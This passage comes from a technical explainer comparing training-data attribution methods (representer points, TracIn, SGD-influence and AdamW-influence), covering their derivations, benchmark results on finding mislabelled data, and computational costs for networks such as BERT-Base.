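The refit has to be precise because, if a gradient G remains when it stops, the sum of contributions differs from the logits by Gh_test/(2λ). With λ = 0.001, the value that Yeh and colleagues used for one CIFAR-10 network, this multiplies any leftover gradient by 500. Stochastic gradient descent is too noisy, so they used either gradient descent with a line search, which tests how far to move at each step, or L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature from recent gradients.

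Refitting also changes the meaning of α. The stored probabilities replace the labels as targets, so α for each class is the original network's probability minus the refitted layer's, divided by 2λn. A wrong label can therefore affect α only through what the original network learned from that label.

Yeh and colleagues compared the probabilities computed from the sums with the network's output on CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of almost 1 on both training and test images. But most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mainly shows agreement on confident predictions.

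### The experiments

To test label repair, Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the training labels for CIFAR-10 images of automobiles and horses, then trained logistic regression to tell the two apart. Test accuracy was only 55%. A simulated reviewer then checked images in order of the size of α for their given label, corrected any wrong labels, and retrained the model. Averaged over five random splits, checking images in this order uncovered about as many wrong labels as using influence functions and led to higher test accuracy.

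This model was trained directly on the labels, so the size of α is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the given label. Ranking the examples by the size of α therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the loss, −log p. The experiment shows that checking the images with the highest training loss works well here, but it does not test the similarity between examples. In Koh and Liang's spam experiment, self-influence had done better than training loss.

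The antelope errors come from a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, with a refitted last layer. One of the four inhibitory images behind the 12 errors was itself misclassified as a deer. Yeh and colleagues inferred that most misclassified antelopes in the training set would also be classified as deer, and 6 of the 8 were. The prediction is weak support for the method, since 12 of the 15 misclassified antelopes in the test set had already been classified as deer.

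On the same dataset, Yeh and colleagues compared representer points with influence functions computed for the last layer. Both methods found sensible training images for a photograph of three grizzly bears, but only representer points did so for a rhino, with similar-looking elephants and zebras among the inhibitory images. Yeh and colleagues considered such inhibitory examples the method's main advantage because they indicate why a network does not choose a class. On MNIST, however, Pruthi and colleagues found that the inhibitory examples selected by representer points did not always resemble the test digit.

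Each training image's contribution can also be traced to pixels in the test image. A sensitivity map marks the pixels that most affect a logit, and differentiating the sum with respect to the test image splits this map into one map per training image. In a zebra example, the training image with the clearest face produced the map most focused on the test animal's face. The paper gives only one example from a preliminary trial on film reviews.

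Out of 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images, more than 300 had an influence function score of exactly zero for every training image, so the scores could not be used to rank the training images. For roughly another 200, the largest score lay between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻²⁸. Every influence score includes the gradient of the test example's loss as a factor, and this gradient almost vanishes when the network gives the right answer a probability close to 1. Representer values are based on logits, which don't flatten out in this way, and they were usable for all the images.

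A score near zero is still a reasonable estimate of how much the loss would change. It doesn't help identify which training examples support a confident prediction, but measuring influence on the logit instead of the loss solves this problem without representer points. Pruthi and colleagues note that both influence functions and TracIn allow this choice.

### Objections and replies

Representer points don't offer the same choice because the theorem applies only to logits, which Pruthi and colleagues count against the method. But one can easily construct an approximate score for the loss by multiplying each class's contribution by minus the derivative of the test example's loss with respect to that class's logit, then summing over classes. If the last layer was trained on the labels, this score equals the dot product of the training and test examples' last-layer gradients, divided by 2λn.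 The score is not an exact decomposition of the loss, and like influence scores, it vanishes for confident predictions.

Another objection is that the method relies on a stationary point, which ordinary training rarely reaches. Refitting largely solves this problem, because an optimiser can solve the convex problem for a single layer to high precision whatever the state of the rest of the network. But the scores then describe the refitted model and may not accurately describe the original.

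Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, showed that the choice of λ can change which training images rank highest. They explained one CIFAR-10 test image using four values of λ between 0.00001 and 0.1. None of the top three images at the smallest value appeared in the top three at any other value. In a refit, α is the difference between the original and refitted outputs divided by λ, so two refits can both match the network's outputs closely and still have their largest α values on different training examples.

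Even for a fixed model, there can be more than one way to write a prediction as an exact sum of contributions from training points. For linear models with squared loss, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses the name "representer decomposition" for a different formula, which multiplies each training label by a weight that depends on the test input. In the one-weight model, this formula gives contributions of 0.125, 0.5 and −0.125. These also add up to 0.5, but the contribution of the point (1, −1) is a sixth of its previous size. *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (2026) also uses weights that depend on the input, and picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. Checking that the terms add up to the logit therefore tests the arithmetic, but it can't establish that the terms assign credit correctly.

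In the 2018 method, α is the same for every test example, so a training example with a large α can appear in many explanations. The one-weight model is an extreme case, because changing the test input to any other positive number rescales all three contributions and leaves their order unchanged. Sui and colleagues found something similar in real networks. Four CIFAR-10 test images with the same predicted class had the same top three training images in the same order, and two positive film reviews had identical top-three lists. Both tasks had only two classes, and these few selected cases don't measure overlap across the test set. Sui and colleagues also found that, in the image task, a training example's rank depended strongly on the part of its score that doesn't involve the test example.

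This casts some doubt on the antelope diagnosis. Yeh and colleagues didn't report whether the four images were also strongly inhibitory for antelopes that the network classified correctly. If they were, they would not explain the 12 errors. Repetition also occurs with TracIn. Pruthi and colleagues found that misclassified training examples were strong proponents or opponents for many test examples, and they filtered these training examples out of their lists.

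Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) defend a fixed α in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*. They list five conditions for attribution scores and prove that only scores of the form αᵢK(xᵢ, x) satisfy them all. One condition is that a training example with no effect on its own prediction must have no effect on any other prediction. Another is that multiplying the scores around a loop of training examples must give the same product in both directions. The second condition is much less obvious than the first, and someone who wants α to depend on the test example could reject it.

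Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained small convolutional networks on two-class versions of four datasets, removed up to 10% of the training examples, starting with the strongest opponents, and retrained. The table gives the average rise in the test example's prediction score, so higher is better. In the "tracked α" column, the similarity still comes from the last layer, but α is the sum of an example's loss derivatives over all the training steps that used it.

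| Dataset | Representer points | Last layer, tracked α | Influence functions | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.51 | 3.44 | 2.56 | 4.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.65 | 2.26 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Toxicity (comments) | 0.37 | 1.34 | 0.26 | 1.59 |
| AG News | 0.86 | 2.14 | 0.75 | 2.18 |

Representer points did worse than TracIn on all four datasets. Changing only α closed at least half of the gap each time, and nearly all of it on AG News. The tracked α doesn't depend on the test example either, so a fixed α can't be the main fault. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the derivatives say little at the end of training because the loss has flattened out by then. (For the two text datasets, they computed influence functions from the last layer only.)

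Tests against retraining are even less favourable. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a benchmark with their software library, *dattri*, and found that representer points did no better than random on neural networks, both for leave-one-out effects and for the LDS. The other methods they tested on neural networks also did no better than random on leave-one-out effects, but several did better on the LDS. Representer points did beat random scores at finding wrong labels, and on all three tests with logistic regression.

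### Successors

Sui and colleagues designed a replacement that needs neither the penalty nor the refit. They assume that the last layer's weights W are already close to a stationary point, and take one small step uphill in the loss to nearby weights W*. Expanding the gradient around W* gives

W ≈ W* − (1/n) Σ H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, W*),

where H is the Hessian of the last layer. Multiplying by the test example's activations again gives the logits as a sum over training examples, once W* is divided equally among them. This method, called RPS-LJE, brings back the inverse Hessian, though only for one layer, and it is close to an influence function. The main differences are that it evaluates the gradients at W* and omits the derivative of the test example's loss.

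Its top images differed between test examples of the same class and did not change with the size of the uphill step. On the automobile-and-horse task, it found about 60 more wrong labels than the 2018 method after checking 40% of the data, a gain of 3 percentage points. The gain on film reviews was about 1 point. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that stopping training early, a common way to prevent overfitting, breaks the assumption that W is near a stationary point.

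*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) kept the refit but replaced the last layer with a support vector machine. The machine's solution depends only on training examples that lie on the margin between classes or on the wrong side of it, so all others score zero. A setting controls how many examples have nonzero scores. This can keep explanations short enough to read, but explanations with too few examples may miss part of the model's behaviour.

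Another extension concerns models with more features than training examples, where developers often penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values because this sets most weights to zero. Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models*, derived the matching decomposition. If ℓᵢ′ is the derivative of example i's loss with respect to its logit, a weight θⱼ that isn't zero satisfies (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ′xᵢⱼ + λ sign(θⱼ) = 0 at the optimum. Multiplying by |θⱼ|/λ and rearranging gives

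θⱼ = Σ αᵢ|θⱼ|xᵢⱼ, where αᵢ = −ℓᵢ′/(λn).

The logit is again a sum of alphas times similarities, but the similarity now weights each feature by |θⱼ|, so features with zero weight drop out. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts with 1.36 million features, deleting the new formula's top proponents lowered the prediction score by 3.73 on average, compared with 2.47 for the 2018 formula and 2.58 for influence functions. The new formula also came first on two other datasets, though the order of the other two methods varied.

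Tsai, Yu and colleagues also studied recommender systems, which predict ratings from a low-rank matrix of users and items. If training penalizes the matrix's singular values, a predicted rating splits exactly into contributions from either other users' ratings of the same item or the same user's ratings of other items. Many recommender systems are trained without this penalty. For these, the researchers assume that training imposes one implicitly, so the split is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

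The original theorem fits best where researchers train a penalised linear classifier on a frozen network's activations, because such a classifier can meet the theorem's conditions without having to imitate an earlier model. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) applies the theorem to logistic-regression classifiers of this kind. For each classifier, it finds the smallest set of training images that accounts for 90% of the total attribution. It also retrains with individual animals left out to check their influence.

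## TracIn, 2020

Influence functions and representer points both start from a finished model and assume that training reached a point where the gradient is zero. TracIn avoids that assumption by following the training run itself. Pruthi and colleagues took the idea from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which gives the change in a function between two points by adding up its slope along the path between them. TracIn applies this to the loss on a test example, along the path the parameters take during training.

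### From the ideal score to a usable one

Suppose each training step uses a single example. Let θₜ be the parameters before step t. The ideal score of a training example z is the total fall in the test example's loss over the steps that used z:

Ideal(z, z_test) = Σ [L(z_test, θₜ) − L(z_test, θₜ₊₁)], summed over the steps t that used z.

The scores of all the training examples add up to the total drop in the test example's loss over training. Each step uses exactly one example, so the sum counts each step's change in loss once. The loss after one step is also the loss before the next, so the intermediate losses cancel, leaving the loss before training minus the loss after it. The proof doesn't require the loss to be convex or training to reach a minimum. The updates don't have to come from gradient descent either, as long as each one uses a single example.

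To compute the ideal score, a developer has to measure the test example's loss before and after every step, and so must choose the test example before training starts. Pruthi and colleagues considered this impractical and replaced the measured change with a first-order approximation. For a short step, the change in loss is roughly the dot product of the gradient with the step:

L(z_test, θₜ₊₁) ≈ L(z_test, θₜ) + ∇L(z_test, θₜ) · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ).

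Stochastic gradient descent with learning rate ηₜ takes the step −ηₜ∇L(z, θₜ), so the loss falls by about

ηₜ ∇L(z_test, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ).

Pruthi and colleagues add this up over the steps that used z and call the total the TracIn score. The score assumes plain gradient descent with short steps, and its error grows with the square of the learning rate.

The one-weight model illustrates both versions. Here it has no penalty on the weight, so each step comes from one training point alone. Training starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 and uses each point once, in the order of the table. The test example is again (1, 1), and its loss starts at 0.5. The last column is for the checkpoint version, described below.

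| Training point | w after the step | Exact drop in test loss | First-order score | Score from a final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.100 | 0.047 |
| (2, 2) | 0.460 | 0.259 | 0.324 | 0.188 |
| (1, −1) | 0.314 | −0.089 | −0.079 | −0.090 |
| Sum | | 0.265 | 0.345 | 0.145 |

The exact drops add up to 0.265, the fall from 0.5 to the final loss of 0.235. The first-order scores add up to 0.345, and most of the excess comes from (2, 2), which causes by far the longest step. Because this loss is convex, a straight-line estimate overstates every drop in loss and understates every rise.

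Real training runs use a batch of examples at each step, and there is no obvious way to divide one measured drop among the examples that caused it together. The first-order version does not have this problem. A batch's gradient is the average of its members' gradients, so the dot product splits into one term per member. With b examples in a batch, the score becomes

TracIn(z, z_test) = (1/b) Σ ηₜ ∇L(z_test, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ), summed over the steps t whose batch contains z.

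If the first training step uses all three points at once, the one-weight model's test loss falls by 0.124. The first-order estimate is 0.133, the sum of 0.033 for (1, 1), 0.133 for (2, 2) and −0.033 for (1, −1).

Even this version needs the parameters from every step. Pruthi and colleagues therefore used k checkpoints, which most developers save anyway:

TracInCP(z, z_test) = Σ ηᵢ ∇L(z_test, θᵢ) · ∇L(z, θᵢ), summed over the checkpoints i = 1, …, k.

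Here θᵢ is the i-th checkpoint and ηᵢ is the learning rate used between the previous checkpoint and that one. The scores add up to roughly the total drop in loss only if training visits each example exactly once between neighbouring checkpoints and keeps the learning rate constant during that time. The gradients at a checkpoint must also resemble those when training used the example. In the one-weight model, a single checkpoint at the end of the pass gives (1, 1) only half its exact score, because both gradients have shrunk by then.

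The 2020 experiments did not meet the first condition. Their checkpoints were often 30 epochs apart (an epoch is one pass through the training set), so training visited each example about 30 times between checkpoints. Pruthi and colleagues say that the score remains useful without the condition, which seems right, but it then only samples gradient comparisons from different stages of training and no longer measures how much each example changed the loss.

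They also see an advantage in discarding the exact order of the training examples, because the order changes from one run to the next. A checkpoint score can also be computed for data the model never trained on, to estimate how much a step on that data would have helped. The sum over checkpoints is a single dot product between the two examples' gradients, each concatenated across the checkpoints, so standard nearest-neighbour software can search for the strongest proponents.

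### The experiments of 2020

The main experiment was a search for wrong labels in CIFAR-10. Pruthi and colleagues first trained a classifier on the correct labels. To imitate real labelling mistakes, they then relabelled 10% of the training images, giving each the wrong label that this classifier rated most likely. A ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, reached 93.4% test accuracy when trained on the clean data but only 87.0% when trained on the corrupted data. It fitted 99.6% of the corrupted training set's labels, so it had learned nearly all the wrong ones.

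Ranking the images by self-influence with TracInCP put more than 80% of the mislabeled ones in the first 20% of the list. Influence functions and representer points each put less than 50% there. Correcting the labels found with TracInCP and retraining also improved test accuracy more than doing the same with either of the other methods.

Pruthi and colleagues computed all of these scores from the last layer only. Inverting the Hessian of the whole network would have taken too much computation, so they computed influence functions as if the earlier layers were frozen. They also restricted TracInCP to the last layer, the only layer for which representer points exist. This makes the comparison fair, but the result isn't evidence about how TracIn or influence functions perform on a whole network.

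With the layer held fixed, the obvious remaining difference is when in training the gradients are taken. A network that has fitted almost every wrong label has little loss on them, so the final model's gradients contain little information about the errors. TracInCP also used checkpoints from epoch 30 onwards, when the network had probably not yet learned many of the wrong labels. This would also explain why tracking α over all of training helped representer points in Tsai and colleagues' experiments.

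In the last layer, an example's self-influence at one checkpoint is the squared length of its loss gradient with respect to the logits, multiplied by the squared length of its last hidden activations. Summing this over checkpoints therefore ranks examples roughly by how long the network kept assigning their labels a low probability. The average training loss over the same checkpoints would measure something similar without gradients, but Pruthi and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

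Among the top 10% of images, the checkpoint from epoch 30 exposed more mislabelled deer and frogs, while the one from epoch 150 exposed more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learns different classes at different times. Weighting all the checkpoints equally, instead of by learning rate, gave similar results. This is a little surprising, because the learning rate fell by a factor of 1,000 during training, so the official formula gives the last checkpoints almost no weight. Perhaps the gradients at those checkpoints were too small for the weights to matter.

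Pruthi and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on MNIST, using a network with three hidden layers and 240,000 parameters. The network was small enough for them to compute first-order scores at every training step and for every layer, with random projection to reduce the gradients' dimension. For 100 test images, they compared each step's first-order estimate with the actual change in loss and found a correlation of 0.978. This is good evidence that the first-order approximation holds for a single step at ordinary learning rates. But the comparison measures the effect of a whole batch, so it doesn't test how credit is divided among the examples in the batch or whether removing an example would change the trained model.

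TracIn also found wrong labels faster than the other two methods on MNIST, and computing it at every step was only slightly better than using checkpoints. This comparison is less convincing, partly because the influence function scores came from a noisy randomised estimate that sometimes failed to converge. The network also reached only 89.9% accuracy on a training set with 10% wrong labels, which suggests that it had learned the clean labels and hardly any of the wrong ones. If so, listing the images with the highest loss would probably have exposed most of the errors.

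The choice of checkpoints affects how closely TracIn's scores match those computed from every training step. On MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of training gave a closer match than the last checkpoint. Adding checkpoints improved the match, especially if they came from periods when the loss was falling quickly. Pruthi and colleagues advise against using checkpoints from the very start of training, when the loss fluctuates, or from after convergence, when gradients are tiny. They also warn that using only the final model could give noisy results.

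Later papers have not always summed over several checkpoints. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), the TracIn baseline uses only the final checkpoint, so it is just a gradient dot product on the trained model. A poor result for this baseline is therefore weak evidence against the 2020 method. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues still present the checkpoint sum as the practical form of TracIn, but caution that evaluating gradients only at selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

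Pruthi and colleagues also gave examples of the scores in use, which they did not present as an evaluation. They applied TracInCP to the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The opponents of a Boston terrier were French bulldogs, and those of a chameleon included a similar lizard, broccoli and jackfruit. In a text classifier trained on encyclopedia entries, the opponents of an article about the Spanish politician Manuel Azaña were articles about artists with political connections, such as a pop singer who was also a politician. These entries are labeled "artist", so training on them weakens the link between political words and the label "office holder".

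In a third case, a model of Californian house prices, the examples with high self-influence came from densely populated areas. Pruthi and colleagues interpreted high self-influence as a sign that the model has memorised an example. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) also uses TracIn's self-influence as a proxy for memorisation. It studies language models that pass their activations through the same layers several times, and splits the score by pass.

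### What later training does to an example's effect

TracIn counts only the immediate effect of a training step, but later steps can erase or amplify that effect. In *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (2019), Hara, Nitanda and Maehara had already worked out how to follow an example's effect to the end of training.

They compare the real run with a hypothetical one that starts from the same parameters and uses the same batches in the same order, but leaves out one example's gradient. They call the resulting difference in parameters the SGD-influence. Suppose the example appears once, at step s, in a batch of b. Immediately afterwards, the two runs differ by

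δ = (ηₛ/b) ∇L(z, θₛ).

At the next step, the two runs compute their gradients at slightly different parameters. The gradients therefore differ by about Hₜδ, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. Subtracting the learning rate times this difference leaves (I − ηₜHₜ)δ. The same thing happens at every later step, so the difference at the end of training is approximately

(I − η_T₋₁H_T₋₁) … (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) (ηₛ/b) ∇L(z, θₛ).

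The dot product of this vector with the test example's gradient at the end of training estimates the change in that example's loss. TracIn leaves out the product of step matrices and uses the test example's gradient at step s instead of the one at the end of training.

In the one-weight model, the step on (1, 1) raises w by 0.1. The loss on (2, 2) has a curvature of 4, so the second step multiplies this difference by 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. The third step, where the curvature is 1, multiplies it by 0.9, leaving 0.054. Skipping (1, 1) in training raises the final test loss by 0.039, less than half of the 0.095 that the ideal TracIn score assigns to this point.

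Moving (1, 1) from first to last in the training order lowers its ideal TracIn score from 0.095 to 0.052, because the test loss is flatter by the time training reaches it. The effect of skipping it rises from 0.039 to 0.052, because no later step can undo its contribution. The two measures are equal for the last example in a run, but for earlier examples they can move in opposite directions.

Erasure is strongest when later examples teach the same thing, as (2, 2) does here. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text about quantum computing used early in a language model's training. The text has little influence on the final model if many similar texts follow, but its influence lasts if few do. Amplification happens where the loss curves downwards, because 1 − ηH is then greater than 1.

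Hara and colleagues compute these effects by going through the training steps in reverse, starting with the test example's final gradient u. At each step, they take the dot product of u with the gradients of the examples in the batch, then replace u with u − ηHu, which takes one Hessian-vector product. Pruthi and colleagues knew this work but considered the Hessian calculation useful mainly for the ideal score, which they had already set aside because it requires choosing the test example in advance. The backward pass doesn't require that, since it runs after training. But it needs the parameters from every step, and according to Bae and colleagues, the largest network anyone had applied it to exactly by 2024 had about 300,000 parameters.

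To check their estimates, Hara and colleagues drew training sets of 200 examples from three datasets and reran training without each example in turn. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. For logistic regression, their estimates averaged between 0.93 and 0.95, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for influence functions. For a network with two hidden layers of eight units, they averaged 0.75 on one dataset and 0.45 on the other two, compared with 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27 for influence functions. The network tests put influence functions at a disadvantage, because Hara and colleagues used damping of 1.0, a hundred times as much as Koh and Liang. Hara and colleagues' method also doesn't solve the problem of long runs, because for non-convex losses the bound on its error grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

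They also removed harmful images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that the retrained networks made fewer mistakes. Tracing only the last epoch took less storage than tracing all 20 and worked about as well. But in the main version of this experiment, the retraining left the images out only in the last epoch, which gave an advantage to tracing that epoch alone.

The missing product also separates TracIn from influence functions. Suppose training uses an example repeatedly, with the same gradient g and the same Hessian H each time. The last use contributes ηg to the final parameters, the one before contributes η(I − ηH)g, and so on. Over many steps these contributions add up to H⁻¹g, by the same series that LiSSA uses. If each use kept its full effect, as TracIn assumes, K steps would contribute ηKg.

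Bae and colleagues derive what happens in between. After K steps, the gradient's component along a direction with curvature σ has the weight

(1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ.

This factor is close to ηK along gentle directions, as in TracIn, and close to 1/σ along steep ones, as in influence functions. Later training steps erase the effect of much earlier ones along steep directions but largely preserve it along gentle ones. In the earlier two-weight example, the curvatures were 4 and 0.25, the test example had the gradient (1, 1) and the training example had (1, −0.5). With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula gives a score of +0.04 after 2 steps and −1.6 after 100. TracIn's score stays positive, growing from 0.1 to 5. TracIn should therefore work best early in training, and influence functions near convergence.

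Bae and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. On networks trained close to convergence, influence functions had a higher LDS than TracIn with six checkpoints. TracIn did better than influence functions on two datasets with partly corrupted labels, where they stopped training after three epochs to avoid overfitting. Their method, SOURCE, which approximates the product of step matrices from a few checkpoints, beat both. They also tested Hydra, a 2021 method that follows the whole training run but sets every Hessian to zero, and concluded that an accurate Hessian matters for good attribution. This is fairly direct evidence that leaving out the product reduces accuracy.

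*Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction* (2025) reaches a similar diagnosis from Bayesian statistics. It derives both methods from a single expression for the effect of removing an example. Influence functions approximate a correction term in that expression, and TracIn ignores it. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues find TracIn more intuitive but think neither method is clearly better as a concept. They point out that predicting the result of retraining is often not the user's final goal. That is a fair defence of TracIn for finding wrong labels, but when the user does want to know what removing an example would do, adding checkpoints will not make up for what TracIn leaves out.

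Wang and colleagues extended the fuller calculation to larger models by approximating each Hessian with products of per-example gradients and compressing them. They trained Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. A batch's average influence on the final model was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. In a separate test, they selected the most useful batches during training. Selecting only in the early and late periods, which made up less than half of the run, helped as much as selecting throughout. Selecting only in the first period, under 4% of the run, gave about half the benefit.

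### Optimisers other than SGD

TracIn's second omission is the optimiser's effect on each update. The formula assumes that an example moves the parameters by the learning rate times its gradient, but developers train most modern models with AdamW. For each parameter, AdamW divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. It also shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

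On the first step, the division leaves only the gradient's sign. In the one-weight model, starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, a first step on either (1, 1) or (2, 2) would raise w to 0.1 and lower the test loss by 0.095. The gradients are −1 and −4, so TracIn would give the second point four times as much credit for the same result. On later steps, an example also affects the running averages, and through them the steps that follow.

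Pruthi and colleagues noted that the first-order formula has to change for other optimisers, but expected the checkpoint version to keep its form. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the mismatch between formula and optimiser matters. In this comparison they tested Wang and colleagues' efficient version of SGD-influence, a fuller relative of TracIn, rather than TracIn itself. They compared it with a new method, AdamW-influence, which follows a small change in one example's gradient through the parameters and both of the optimiser's running averages. The backward pass for AdamW-influence takes about three times as much computation and memory.

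The true effects come from leaving single training examples out of recorded AdamW runs and repeating the rest of the training. The table gives the Spearman correlation between estimated and true effects at the middle of the three learning rates in the main comparison.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.0001 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
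| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00005 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000002 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The GPT-2 result comes from continued training on encyclopedia text for three epochs, with 50 randomly chosen training examples. Correcting for the optimiser, with nothing else changed, nearly doubled the correlation. When Deng and colleagues trained the MNIST networks with plain SGD instead, the order reversed. For the fully connected network at a learning rate of 0.001, SGD-influence reached 0.71 and AdamW-influence only 0.05. So which formula works better depends on which optimiser trained the model.

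TracIn makes the same assumption about the optimiser, so it should have the same mismatch, but the 0.43 correlation was not measured on TracIn. TracIn's correlation could be lower, because it also leaves out the product of step matrices, or conceivably higher, because it avoids the errors that build up in that product.

Those errors are large. With the optimiser corrected, the correlation for Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate tested and 0.28 at the highest. A high learning rate makes each straight-line approximation less accurate, and a long run accumulates more of these errors. On the MNIST networks, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested when the batch was used in the last few steps.

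One of their experiments included TracIn and used attribution scores to choose fine-tuning data for Llama 3.2-1B. They scored a small sample of an instruction dataset, kept the best half, and retrained the model on it. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on a set of questions and answers. Perplexity was 2.15 with TracIn's selection and 1.96 with AdamW-influence's. When they kept 80% of the data and trained only a small set of added parameters, the figures were 1.91 and 1.87, a difference within the noise. Because AdamW-influence corrects both of TracIn's omissions, this comparison can't show which matters more.

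Deng and colleagues also tested how far ahead to measure an example's effect. While training the fully connected network on MNIST, they repeatedly chose the half of each candidate batch that would most reduce the validation loss a given number of steps later. Of the horizons they tried (2, 5, 10 and 25 steps), the best was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. TracIn's score for a step leaves out the example's effect on later steps, so it probably omits useful information, but at high learning rates, measuring the effect much further ahead also made the selection worse.

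## What the three methods cost as networks grow

Computing attribution scores for a large network can require accounting for the curvature of the loss, computing a gradient for every training example, storing those gradients, and repeating some of the computation for each new test example. The three methods require different amounts of each, so a method can look fast or slow depending on which steps a comparison includes.

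### How the costs scale

Let p be the number of parameters, n the number of training examples, k the number of checkpoints and m the number of test examples. The counts below ignore constant factors.

The most direct way to compute influence functions is to build the Hessian and invert it. Koh and Liang put this at np² + p³ operations for n training examples and p parameters, because each example adds a p × p matrix of second derivatives to the total and inverting the result takes about p³ operations. LiSSA can instead be used to find s_test, the test example's gradient multiplied by the inverse Hessian. Running it r times for t steps each takes rtp operations. Computing the training examples' gradients and their dot products with s_test takes another np operations, so the total for one test example is np + rtp. When rt is about as large as n, as in Koh and Liang's MNIST test, finding s_test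 is comparable to a few passes through the training set, but it has to be repeated for every test example.

TracIn doesn't use the Hessian, but summing over k checkpoints multiplies the gradient work by k. Representer points need one forward pass per training example and one refit of the last layer. In the table, d is the number of activations in the last hidden layer and c is the number of classes.

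| Cost | Influence functions (LiSSA) | Representer points | TracIn (checkpoints) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | mrtp | none | none |
| Passes over the training set | np | np, forward only | knp |
| Storage, if kept for reuse | np | n(d + c) | knp |
| Comparisons with m test examples | mnp | mnd | mknp |

Comparing gradients takes far less work than computing them. For a language model with p parameters, computing the gradient for a text of T tokens takes roughly 6pT operations, while comparing two gradients with a dot product takes 2p. At 128 tokens, computing the gradient therefore takes almost 400 times as many operations as comparing it with another. This lets one pass over the training set serve many test examples, if those examples are all known in advance and their gradients fit in memory.

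Hammoudeh and Lowd report that finding s_test can take several hours for a single test example. They point out that with enough test examples, even methods based on retraining may be faster than influence functions, because the same retrained models work for every test example.

### A worked case: BERT-Base

BERT-Base is a language model from 2018 with 110 million parameters. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned it on MNLI, a collection of about 433,000 sentence pairs, to decide whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. The last layer turns 768 activations into three logits, so it has 2,304 weights. The table counts all the pairs as training examples and uses four-byte (32-bit) numbers.

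| | Whole network | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 110 million | 2,304 |
| One gradient | 0.44 GB | 9 KB |
| All training gradients, per checkpoint | 190 TB | 4 GB |
| Hessian | 48 PB | 21 MB |
| Operations to build and invert the Hessian | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10¹² |

A processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would need more than 400 years to build and invert the full Hessian, but only a fraction of a second to do the same for the last layer's Hessian. TracIn doesn't need a Hessian, but storing its gradients for six checkpoints would take more than 1.1 PB for the whole network, compared with 24 GB for the last layer.

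The last layer's gradients take even less space if the developer stores only their factors. Each gradient is the outer product of three loss derivatives and 768 activations, so 771 numbers can replace its 2,304 entries, reducing the 4 GB to 1.3 GB. Representer points use the same activations. Pruthi and colleagues criticise the refit as memory-intensive because it needs the whole training set at once, but at this size the data fit easily on one GPU.

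In their 2022 paper on language data, Yeh and colleagues write that the number of parameters is a computational problem for all three methods. They add that people usually get around it by using only the last layer, often without saying so.

The saving from using only the last layer depends on how many outputs the model has. The last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet connects 2,048 activations to 1,000 classes, so it has about 2 million weights and a Hessian of 17 TB. Storing one checkpoint's last-layer gradients for 1.28 million images would take about 10 TB, which helps explain why Pruthi and colleagues used random projection to shorten each gradient to 1,472 numbers. GPT-2 small has a logit for each of 50,257 tokens, so its last layer has 39 million weights, almost a third of the whole model, and a Hessian of about 6 PB. Restricting attribution to the last layer doesn't make the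 Hessian manageable for a language model.

### Why training doesn't supply per-example gradients

Attribution needs a separate gradient for each training example. Training runs every example forward and backward through the network, but the software normally returns only the average gradient of each batch and does not compute the separate gradients, even as an intermediate step.

For a linear layer, one example's gradient is the product of two matrices, one holding the layer's inputs and the other the derivatives of the loss with respect to its outputs. Ordinary training stacks the whole batch into two large matrices and multiplies them once, which sums the examples' gradients. *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (2022) explains that keeping the gradients separate takes B smaller products for a batch of B examples. It also takes memory for B results. The number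 of operations is about the same, but GPUs handle one large product much more efficiently than many small ones.

Differentially private training also depends on per-example gradients, because it needs the length of each one to limit how far any single example can move the model. *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* (2022) warns that computing each gradient explicitly can increase memory use and computation by several orders of magnitude.

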